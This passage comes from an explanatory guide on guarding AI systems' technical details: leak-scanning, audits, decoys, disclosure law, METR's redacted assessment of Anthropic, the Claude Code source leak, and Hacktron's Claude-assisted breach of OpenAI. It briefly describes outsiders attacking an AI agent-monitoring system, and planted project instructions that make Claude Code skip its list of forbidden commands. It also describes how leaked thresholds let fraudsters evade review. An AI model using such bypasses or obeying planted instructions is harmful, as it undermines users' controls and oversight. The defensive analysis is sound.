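### Checks built into tools

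Technical controls can stop an attack even when employees forget their training. Fortune (2024) reports that a group with suspected links to China posed as a ChatGPT user and sent support emails with malicious attachments to OpenAI's staff. The attachments could have taken screenshots and stolen data, but OpenAI said its existing security controls stopped the attempt. It therefore did not have to rely on every employee being suspicious of a customer asking for help. OWASP likewise suggests malware detection on engineers' computers, because the training data they work with can be sensitive.

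The most useful checks for technical details are probably routine ones. New folders can be private by default, and links to shared files can expire after 30 days. A public code repository can block files that contain "days_since_new_payee", and the mail system can hold messages that contain it.

Such checks produce false alarms, and even a low error rate can hide a real leak among them. If the bank sends 50,000 emails a day and its scanner wrongly stops 0.1% of them, someone has to review 50 harmless messages a day. If there is one real leak a month, that is about 1,000 false alarms per leak over 20 working days, and the reviewer will soon approve messages without reading them. The bank should restrict the scanner to distinctive phrases from Restricted entries and accept that it will miss leaks that don't contain them.

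It will also miss thieves who rephrase the text. Ding copied only the text of the documents, which defeated checks that depended on marks in them. A scanner that looks for the words themselves would have had a better chance of catching him, but a screenshot would defeat most scanners of this kind too.

If the bank can't afford both scanning tools and training, it should start with the tools, since they check files every day without relying on staff to remember the rules. Training then has to cover what the tools can't detect, such as a conversation over dinner at a conference, and new kinds of technical detail that nobody has yet added to the scanner.

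### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor checks whether a control works, which takes more than reading the policy. OWASP notes that newer regulation tends to prescribe outcomes instead of particular controls, so organisations need a way to show that they have reduced their risks sufficiently. The auditor can be an employee, but not one who runs the control.

| Evidence | What to check |
|---|---|
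| A random sample of register entries | Whether the owner still works there and agrees with the level, and whether the listed copies are the only ones |
| A random sample of real files | Whether the details in them appear in the register |
| The current list of accounts that can open each Restricted detail | Whether it matches the readers in the register |
| Access logs, with the personnel records of people who left or changed teams | How many days passed before their access ended, and whether they copied anything unusual before leaving |
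| Records of access requests and publication reviews | Whether reviewers ever refused or changed anything, and why |
| The last two reviews of what outsiders can learn | Whether the leaks found in the first had gone by the second |
| Contracts and deletion records from suppliers | Whether the supplier can show where it kept the material |

The second row is easy to forget. Checking entries in the register can reveal errors in what the bank listed, but not details it failed to list. To find those, the auditor has to start from a notebook or chat channel and check whether the details in it are in the register.

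A small random sample can reveal a serious problem. If one entry in ten is wrong, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one error, and a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance. But a sample of 20 with no errors is only weak evidence that all the entries are correct, because if 5% were wrong, the auditor would still find no errors about 36% of the time.

The review rule is a good place to require a comparison between the readers approved in the register and the accounts that actually have access. The register limits the configuration file to 70 readers. If 400 accounts can open it, that limit is not being enforced. Such a count might have been useful to Google's lawyers before the trial.

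Auditors should also simulate a leak. With permission, one of them could write a fake Restricted document, paste its text into a notes application, save it as a PDF and upload it to a personal account, as Ding did. The auditor should then measure how long it takes for someone to call about the upload. If nobody calls, the auditor should find out whether the system failed to record the upload or recorded it but nobody checked the record, because the two faults need different fixes.

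### Decoy documents

No honest employee has a reason to open a decoy document, so any access to one deserves attention. Decoys therefore avoid the scanner's problem with false alarms. OWASP's other examples of AI decoys include data servers that look like development machines, with names such as "lab".

The bank might write a two-page decoy file called "Fraud review limits, draft", put it in a folder beside the real documentation, and set the system to alert the security team when anyone opens it. The file could also include a fake access key that raises an alarm when someone tries to use it. This alarm still works after a thief has copied the file to another computer, where the bank can't see who opens it.

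A false lower limit is safer if it is above the real one, which is 600. If the decoy put it at 500, a fraudster who believed it would keep every payment below 500 and avoid investigation. If the decoy put it at 700, the fraudster would aim just below 700, where investigators are looking. The bank can also put a slightly different number in each copy, such as 690 in one folder and 710 in another, so that if one of them turns up on a criminal forum, the bank can tell which copy leaked.

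Decoys have become harder to run since offices began using AI assistants. An assistant that indexes every folder will open the decoy each night and set off the alarm, and it may later give an honest investigator the wrong limit from it. The simplest solution is to keep decoys out of the index. A more ambitious one is to put a decoy in a separate index that returns only the file's name, and log who searches for it and then tries to open it.

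Only a few people should know which documents are fake, including the auditor, who can open one from an ordinary staff account to test the response. But decoys mostly catch people who are exploring. Someone like Ding, copying documents from his own field, might recognise a fake or never come across it.

### Signs that the control exists only on paper

An auditor who has a single afternoon could look for these:

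- Every register entry has the same review date, and nobody has changed a level since the first version.
- The owner of a Restricted detail learns of it from the auditor.
- Reviewers have approved every request, most of them within a few minutes.
- The system keeps logs, but no one can name the last time a person read them.
- Everyone has finished the training course, and three engineers give three different answers about what they may paste into a chatbot.
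- The policy has no rule for AI agents, although the staff use them daily.
- A former contractor's account still works.
- Nobody has reported a mistake in a year. In a bank with dozens of people handling sensitive details, that more likely means that staff are afraid to report mistakes, or don't recognise them, than that they made none.

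## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

An auditor can inspect the bank's settings in private, but most people outside the bank know only what it publishes. #DISCRETE gives the bank a reason to publish less. OWASP asks organisations to weigh it against #AI TRANSPARENCY. OWASP lists that control among the measures that limit the harm from a misbehaving model, so the conflict is partly between two kinds of protection. If the bank hid how often its assistant gives wrong answers, attackers might learn a little less, but customers would be more likely to trust a wrong answer.

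A less detailed statement can often satisfy both controls. OWASP recommends telling users at the start what an AI agent may do, using a fixed list that the agent didn't write. The bank classified its assistant's tools and permissions as Confidential, but it can still tell customers that the assistant answers questions, looks up balances and freezes lost cards. It can leave out the tools' internal names, the inputs they accept and the checks made before each tool runs.

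### Who needs which details

Fraudsters can read anything the bank publishes. If a detail would help them, the bank can still share it privately with someone who needs it, so it has to consider each group of readers separately.

| Reader | What the reader has to decide | Details that help | Details the reader can usually do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Whether to trust the system, and whether to complain | Its purpose, limits and error rates | Filter settings and system prompts |
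| Business customers | Whether it suits their own product | Results on similar tasks, known failures, input limits | Training code |
| Regulators | Whether it obeys the law | Design documents, test reports, risk assessments | Passwords and access keys |
| Auditors | Whether the controls work | Real settings, logs and records | Copies to take away |
| Vetted researchers | Whether the organisation's claims are true | Access to the system or its data, and freedom to publish conclusions | Anything unrelated to their question |

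Some members of the public may need more information than a typical user does. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* mentions academics whose research relies on commercial models, policymakers who have to regulate them, and consumers who want redress for harm.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a note in June 2025 on what companies should share about the risks of their most advanced models. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, the options included disclosure to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR also cautioned that competitors might learn something useful and that developers might avoid looking for risks they would have to report. Requiring developers to list the tests they didn't run would reduce the second problem.

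Details can also leak through each private reader. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy with six levels. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The bank should ask a researcher about such precautions before sending a file, or let the researcher read it on the bank's own computers.

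### The case for openness

Outsiders find faults that a system's makers have missed, even when the makers employ many security specialists. In a test published in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, where its tester worked with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Because the testers worked by arrangement with the companies, these results support letting in vetted testers more than they support publishing the monitoring rules.

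Users need information to judge whether a system suits them. A smaller bank buying the fraud model would need to know that the model was trained on private customers' payments, because it might do badly on payments between companies.

Openness also lets other people check what a company claims. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what can happen when they can't. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have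 told readers more. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its estimate, but many readers probably assumed a lower number.

Readers of such reports may suspect that "security" is an excuse for keeping secrets from competitors. Companies are entitled to trade secrets, but these protect the company's income, whereas withholding details for security is supposed to protect the system and its users. The public has less reason to accept a company hiding a risk to protect its income. If attackers were the main reason for secrecy, companies with similar products would presumably withhold similar things.

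### How much developers disclose

AI developers differ widely in how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover how a company builds its main model, how the model works and how people use it.

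IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or the steps they take to reduce them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, since Wan and colleagues added indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

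The method may also favour companies that cooperate, because a company that writes its own report can probably earn points that outsiders would miss. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own reports, while the index team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic.

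The type of customer a company serves seems to strongly affect how much it discloses. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high, on average, as the other nine on the section covering how a model is made. Business buyers can ask questions before they sign a contract, which may explain the gap. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

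Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, the computing power used in training, and the use and effects of their models after release. Of these, only details of the training data would be obviously useful for preparing an attack. This supports the suspicion that companies withhold information for commercial reasons, but doesn't prove it, because some companies may not have collected figures on their models' effects.

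An organisation shouldn't treat 100 as a target. The index rewards disclosure, and its score has no deduction for a detail that helps attackers.

### What the law requires

Some disclosure is now mandatory. The table covers the main duties under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Who receives the information | Main technical details |
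|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Authorities, and bodies that certify systems | Architecture, design choices, training data, test reports, security measures |
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Architecture, number of parameters, training method, data sources, computing power, energy use |
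| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Providers of general-purpose models | Companies that build the model into their own systems | Architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, type and origin of the data |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | The public | A summary of the content used for training |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The public | Intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add their safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments |

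High-risk systems are those the Act lists as sensitive, such as systems for assessing who can have a loan. The bank's fraud model isn't one of them, because the entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Article 11 was originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers should therefore check the current text of the Act before planning around a date.

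The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of most free, open-source models don't need to prepare the documents in Annexes XI and XII, but the exemption excludes models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers of those models also have to document their evaluations and adversarial tests.

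Much of this documentation would be useful to an attacker. Article 78 therefore requires authorities, certifying bodies and everyone else who helps apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only what they strictly need, must protect it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Since someone could still break into an authority's computers, a provider should record in its asset register each copy it hands over. The article doesn't bind ordinary customers, so a provider that discloses its architecture to them under Annex XII needs a confidentiality clause in the contract.

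The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show compliance. Its transparency chapter contains a form that marks who should receive each item. Authorities get the number of parameters to two significant figures, for example, while companies that build on the model get only a broad range. Developers who sign the chapter agree to keep the documentation up to date, retain old versions for ten years and normally answer requests from companies that build on their models within 14 days. The chapter also encourages them to consider publishing some of the information. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

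Individual customers may also be entitled to an explanation. EU data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind important automated decisions. In February 2025, in a case about a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to an authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A single blocked payment probably wouldn't count as an important decision, but closing somebody's account might.

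SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks (roughly, risks of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage).

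A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers would learn almost nothing from "Redacted for security reasons", so a more useful note might be "We removed two paragraphs about a way around our filter because we haven't fixed it yet."

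The law treats trade secrets as a valid ground for withholding information, so a developer doesn't need to present a commercial redaction as a security measure. But laws don't identify everything that needs protection. OWASP warns that they mostly concern harm to individuals and society, and that the AI Act doesn't cover the risk to a company's secrets.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They concluded in November that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

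According to METR's summary, quoted by the newsletter author thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of its training methods, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with staff. Anthropic excluded some especially sensitive topics and refused a small number of requests. METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages for Anthropic to redact.

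According to METR's statement on the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions, reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR included a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

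These terms kept Anthropic from suppressing the verdict, but readers can't check the reasoning behind it. Much of the withheld evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Its independence makes its judgement more credible, but another expert might still have interpreted the same evidence differently.

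Redactions have mattered less in METR's other work. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR also stated that the companies involved in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. In the November assessment, most of the evidence was itself secret, because finding out why research has sped up requires looking at the methods that sped it up.

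Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers advance. Co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The information was commercially sensitive, and it might show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

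Anthropic had a different reason from these two for #DISCRETE, which was to keep information from well-funded developers, most of them acting legally. A more efficient training method could help a rival build a stronger model, but it would be of little use to somebody trying to jailbreak Claude. The secrecy may also have to last longer. A company can publish a flaw in its filter once it has fixed the flaw, whereas a research method stays sensitive until competitors find it or something better.

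The argument about a roadmap is serious if faster AI development is dangerous, as METR fears. But redactions that slow down rivals also protect Anthropic's lead, and KSL reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month. Outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or commercial reasons. Anthropic let METR see most of the data and publish unwelcome conclusions, including that the company's August report had understated the acceleration, so it probably wasn't mainly trying to hide bad news. But METR doesn't compete with Anthropic, so its access to the data doesn't show which of the two reasons was behind the redactions.

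thezvi accepted the redactions as the price of getting the report, and suggested that Congress demand the full version. A second independent reviewer with the same access would be another option. If both reached the same conclusion separately, the public would have better grounds for believing it, and rivals would learn nothing more.

### A review before publication

The bank has less at stake, but it faces the same choice whenever an employee wants to publish a paper, give a talk or release a model card (a short document that describes a model's purpose, performance and limits). A reviewer can work through the draft with its author.

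1. List every technical detail in the draft, including those in charts, screenshots and footnotes.
2. Name a reader who needs each detail and the decision it would help that reader make. If neither of them can name one, the detail stays in only if it gives attackers nothing.
3. Estimate the gain to attackers, as the bank did for its register. Consider the detail together with what the bank has already published.
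4. Choose what to do with the detail: publish, generalise, delay or restrict.

Publishing a detail is right when the law requires it, when attackers would gain little from it, or when they could easily find it anyway. Generalising means giving a less exact version that still meets the reader's need. Delay suits a detail that is dangerous only for now, such as a flaw that engineers are fixing. The reviewer should set a date to reconsider, because a delay without one easily becomes a refusal. Restricting means sending the detail privately to the people who need it.

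The bank's formula for expected losses can help with the third step. For example, publishing the review rule would give it to every attacker and raise the expected loss from 290,000 to 500,000 euros a year.

The reviewer should record the reason for each refusal and keep "helps attackers" separate from "helps competitors". If the reason is that a detail would help attackers, the reviewer has to name the step in an attack that it would make easier. An author who disagrees should be able to appeal to someone outside both the security team and the product team. The bank also needs a deadline for each review, perhaps five working days, or authors will start to avoid the process.

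Research papers are a difficult case because other scientists need enough detail to repeat the work. The bank's researchers could run their method on a public dataset as well as on the bank's payments, then publish the full code and settings for the public version. Other researchers could then test the method without learning how the bank has configured its product. They still couldn't check the results on the bank's payments, and the paper should state this plainly.

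### Six lines from a model card

Suppose the bank drafts a public model card for its fraud model, which it has decided to sell to smaller banks to run on their own computers.

| Draft line | Who needs it | Gain to attackers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model scores payments for fraud. Do not use it to decide who gets a loan." | Everyone | None | Publish |
| "It learned from private customers' payments made between 2023 and 2025." | Buyers | Hardly any | Publish |
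| "It wrongly blocks 0.2% of honest payments, and 0.5% for customers over 75." | Customers, buyers, regulators | Hardly any | Publish |
| "It catches 90% of stolen-card fraud, but only 40% of fraud that involves a new payee." | Buyers and the bank's supervisor | Large | Generalise in public, and give the full figures to buyers and the supervisor |
| "We let payments that score from 600 to 850 go through, then check the account within a day." | The supervisor and auditors | Large | Restrict |
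| "Testers found that splitting a transfer into small amounts lowers its score. We are working on a fix." | Buyers now, researchers later | Large until the fix works | Delay in public, and warn buyers privately |

The bank will most want to hide the third line. A customer who makes 500 honest payments a year can expect one to be wrongly blocked, while a customer over 75 who makes the same number can expect two or three. That looks bad, and it may be a sign of unfair treatment. But security is no reason to remove the line, because it would hardly help a fraudster, who would learn only that the model is stricter with older people's accounts.

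For the fourth line, the bank can't publish the 90% and leave out the 40%, because readers would think the model is better than it is. If 70% of fraud attempts involve stolen cards and the rest involve new payees, the overall rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%. On the card, the bank can state that the model catches about three quarters of fraud and advise customers to phone a new payee on a number they already know before sending money. This gives customers an honest figure and a way to protect themselves without telling fraudsters where the model is weakest.

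Buyers don't need the fifth line, since each bank will set its own review limits. They need the sixth immediately, because their copies of the model have the same flaw and they could add a temporary check on split transfers. The bank should tell a named person at each buyer about the sixth line, under a confidentiality agreement, and set a date for reconsidering publication.

The published card should also mention what is missing: "We have left out detection rates for particular kinds of fraud because they would help criminals. Buyers and our supervisor have them." A journalist or consumer group that doubts the explanation then knows whom to ask.

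## Responding when details leak

A review before publication catches only the details that somebody means to publish. Technical details can also leak when software exposes a file that nobody chose to release, or when an intruder breaks in. The organisation then has to act before attackers can use the leaked details.

### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code is an Anthropic program that lets Claude edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic distributes it through npm, a public registry of software packages, and scrambles the source code so that it still runs but is hard to read. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 with a source map, a debugging file that engineers use to trace scrambled code back to the original.

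Trend Micro traces the mistake to the packaging tool's default setting, which generates source maps. Anthropic's list of files to leave out didn't cover them. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the source map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the complete code. If so, a second safeguard failed, since strangers shouldn't have been able to download the archive. Chaofan Shou, who found the file, posted about it on X, and copies spread across GitHub within hours.

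Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It said that no sensitive customer data or credentials had been exposed, and that it was taking steps to prevent a repeat. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reports that Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, and that Anthropic said nobody had bypassed them. Anthropic's version is arguably more worrying, because it implies that a release could pass every check with the source map inside. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025, so whatever Anthropic changed afterwards didn't prevent this leak.

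Reported sizes of the leak differ slightly. Axios gives 500,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files, while SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* gives 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. The security firm Adversa AI counts 519,000 lines. Rounding explains most of the difference, and the rest may depend on what each source counted as code. *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March instead of 31 March, possibly because of time zones.

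The leaked code was Claude Code's harness, the software around the model that tells it how to use tools and limits what it may do. It also revealed unreleased features and internal data on model performance, but not the weights or the training data. Outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code, so some of the information was recoverable before the leak. TechSpot's *Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code source* describes an "Undercover Mode" in the code, which told Claude to keep internal Anthropic information out of its messages on public projects but did not cover the software's packaging, through which the code leaked.

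### From leaked code to a reported flaw

Users can give Claude Code a list of commands that it must never run. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* reports that in certain circumstances the program stopped checking the list and just prompted the user for approval. An attacker could try to create those circumstances by hiding instructions in a project that a developer downloads. Anthropic's engineers had cut the checks short because the checks sometimes froze the program.

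pete-builds (2026), an online timeline of the leak, dates the finding to 2 or 3 April. On 4 April, Adversa AI added that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the flaw in version 2.1.90. Outsiders therefore needed two or three days to get from the leaked code to a serious flaw, and the fix followed within about two more.

The source code gave Adversa AI information that would have been hard to get from the product. It contained a newer version of the check that didn't have the flaw, but Anthropic hadn't switched it on in public releases. It also contained a comment in which the engineers explained why they thought the shortcut was safe, so readers could see which assumption to attack. Many design notes would be similarly useful to an attacker, because engineers record their assumptions in them.

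But the flaw might have come to light anyway. When it occurred, the program displayed a message that it couldn't make its usual checks, which any user might have noticed. Researchers also find serious flaws in such tools without a leak, as the security company BeyondTrust did in OpenAI's Codex. To measure how much the leaked code helped, someone would have had to run a paired test in which a second team had only the product. The speed of the discovery is also a single result. Other people probably searched the same code, found nothing, and had no reason to publish that.

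There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw, but they did use publicity about the leak to spread malware. OECD's *Claude Code Source Leak Exploited to Spread Credential-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes fake copies of the leaked code that installed a program for stealing passwords and another for routing internet traffic through the victim's computer. These attacks required no knowledge of how Claude Code works. The flaw might also have been unreliable for attackers. SecurityWeek reports that Claude itself refused to run some obviously malicious commands in Adversa AI's tests.

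### Draft documents and a private repository

A few days before the code leak, Fortune reported that anyone could open nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files. They included a draft blog post about an unreleased model, called Mythos in one version and Capybara in another. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the company's publishing system made uploaded files public by default, so staff had to remember to hide each one. Anthropic described the posts as early drafts, but the news reports don't mention how it changed the system. The obvious remedy is to make uploads private by default and have someone without a login regularly try to open them.

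The two leaks were more informative together. The name Capybara also appeared in the leaked source code, where it would have meant little to anyone who hadn't heard about the draft. Paz took it as further evidence that Anthropic was preparing to launch the model. An organisation assessing a leak should therefore look at what has leaked before.

At OpenAI, the asset was the shared code repository that Hacktron AI's researchers reached. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that it holds the company's "algorithmic secrets". The test began on 23 July 2026 and became public in September. (Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, gives dates in June, but the Journal, CBS News and Tom's Hardware all put the test in July.)

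The researchers started with OpenAI's community forum, which ran on another company's software, Discourse. They uploaded an image made to exploit a flaw in the forum's image-processing software, which gave them control of the server. There they found login tokens, strings of characters that prove a user has signed in. OpenAI's systems also accepted these tokens for ChatGPT and Codex, and one belonged to an employee whose Codex account was connected to the private repository. To prove they had access, the researchers proposed a harmless change to a documentation file, then stopped. The whole process took under 72 hours, according to Bradbury (2026) in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*. Claude Opus 4.8 had failed to write a reliable attack on the forum, but Opus 5, released that evening, wrote one overnight.

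Two safeguards failed. Deutscher explains that the image software's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse hadn't installed the fix. OpenAI's own mistake was to let a forum login give access to much more than the forum. It released a fix about 14 hours after Hacktron's report. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* quotes the company as saying that it had narrowed the tokens' permissions and revoked the affected tokens. OpenAI also looked for other weaknesses. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that after this test and an earlier incident, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence, and that they found and fixed several serious problems.

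### What to do, and in what order

Suppose somebody posts on a criminal forum that the bank lets payments scoring between 600 and 850 go through and investigates them afterwards. This is the bank's actual review rule.

To establish what was exposed, the bank compares the post with its register and identifies which version of the rule leaked and which copies contained it. It saves the access logs before anyone deletes stray files, because the logs may show how the rule got out. After the Hacktron test, OpenAI could report that its review of GitHub had found only "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes. An organisation without such records has to assume that an intruder read everything within reach. The bank shouldn't reply to the post, because that would confirm that the numbers are real.

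**The bank should assume that attackers have the leaked rule**, even if the post disappears within an hour, because the first proof that someone used it may be a successful fraud. A lack of alarms shouldn't reassure the bank much. Hacktron tested many companies for the same image flaw, sending thousands of images and repeatedly crashing their image processors. According to TechRadar's *White hat hackers just breached OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude*, it knew of only one company, Shopify, that had noticed. The bank also can't count on a leaked file being too complicated to understand, because AI is removing the "security through complexity" that Hacktron's researchers describe in NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*.

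The bank should replace the leaked details that can be replaced quickly. Others take longer to replace than attackers need to exploit them, so they need a temporary measure as well as a permanent one.

| Leaked detail | Same day | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | Revoke it and issue a new one | Check the logs for earlier use |
| Review rule | Investigate a random sample of payments that score below 600 | Test new limits and install them within a week |
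| List of input features | Look for new accounts that behave exactly as the list would advise | Retrain the model with some different features, which may take months |
| Security test report | Switch off any function with an unfixed flaw | Fix the flaw and have testers try to get around the fix |

The bank can use its formula to estimate the cost of a delay. The leak raises the expected loss from 230,000 euros a year, with protection, to 500,000, an increase of about 5,200 euros a week. But fraudsters may hurry to use the rule before the bank changes it. If 10 of the year's 40 attacks came during a one-week delay, the leak would add 10 × 50,000 × (0.25 − 0.115) = 67,500 euros to the expected loss, where 0.115 is the average success rate when 10% of attackers know the rule. It would then be worth paying for a lot of overtime to introduce the random checks sooner.

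**The bank should retest the system with the leaked knowledge.** Its testers should get everything that leaked, including any comments and explanations, and find out which attacks have become easier. Adversa AI's finding suggests that this test has to start within a day or two, because outsiders will be doing the same work. The testers should also attack the replacement. A fraudster who knows the old limit of 600 will expect the bank to lower it and may keep payments under 500 to be safe.

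**The bank should also correct its inventory and risk figures.** It should add the new version of the rule, the leaked copy and a new estimate of recoverability to the register. The leak is also evidence about how well the bank's protection works. Suppose the bank had thought its measures were equally likely to work, with a 10% chance of a leak each year, or to achieve nothing, with a 30% chance. A leak is three times as likely if they achieve nothing, so the probability that they achieve nothing is now 75%. The chance of another leak next year is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%. At 25%, protection saves only 15,000 euros a year compared with having none, but costs 40,000. The bank should therefore find and close the route by which the rule leaked, or stop paying for measures that don't work.

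**The bank should inform those affected.** Investigators need to know at once that a score below 600 no longer means much, and the company that maintains their software has to check its own copy. The bank should tell anyone who can protect themselves as soon as they can act, even if it hasn't finished the other steps. If personal data also leaked, EU law normally gives the bank 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. Questions may come sooner, since pete-builds records that a member of the US Congress wrote to Anthropic about the Claude Code leak two days after it happened.

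A useful notice explains what happened, who is affected and what they should do. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic described the flaw in Claude Code as "parse-fail fallback deny-rule degradation". Few users would have realised from this that their list of forbidden commands might not have worked. A clearer notice would have told them so, asked them to install version 2.1.90, and suggested checking what the program had run.

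### What takedown requests can and cannot achieve

Anthropic also tried to remove the copies. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law, lets a copyright owner ask a website to take down infringing material. This usually works for exact copies on a large, cooperative site such as GitHub. A takedown makes the material harder for casual readers to find and may help the owner show a court that it took reasonable measures to protect a trade secret.

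The reported size of Anthropic's takedown is misleading because most of the repositories removed were probably not copies of the leaked code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed. The repository that Anthropic named in its notice belonged to a network of forks (linked copies of a project) that included Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository. Anthropic told TechCrunch that the notice had therefore reached more repositories than it intended. According to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak with 8000 Copyright Takedowns*, Anthropic then limited the request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the others.

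GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of mistake. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains that disabling one repository in a network used to disable all of them, so GitHub had begun to require copyright owners to name each fork. An organisation should check its list of forks before and after sending a notice, because taking down strangers' legitimate work angers people when the organisation is already dealing with a leak. It must also follow up, because under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, GitHub treats the notice as withdrawn if a user changes the material and the owner doesn't respond for more than two weeks.

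A takedown can't remove files that people have already saved, and *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks before Anthropic removed the package. It also doesn't easily stop people from rewriting the program. SecurityWeek describes how two people with ten AI agents recreated it in a few hours, and The Decoder reports that versions in other programming languages stayed online. Anthropic's legal claim may also have been weak. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* notes that Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of the code, and that US courts have refused copyright for works made entirely by AI.

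The bank has even less to gain from a takedown request, because copyright doesn't protect two numbers. A criminal forum would probably ignore the request or publish it as proof that the numbers are real. The bank would do better to spend its first day on the random checks.

### Whether a leak can help defenders

The Claude Code leak seems to have had one good result. The flaw was already in the product, where a criminal could have found it, and Anthropic apparently fixed it within days of Adversa AI's report. Without the leak, the newer check might have stayed off for longer. Supporters of open design expect outside reviewers to bring this benefit.

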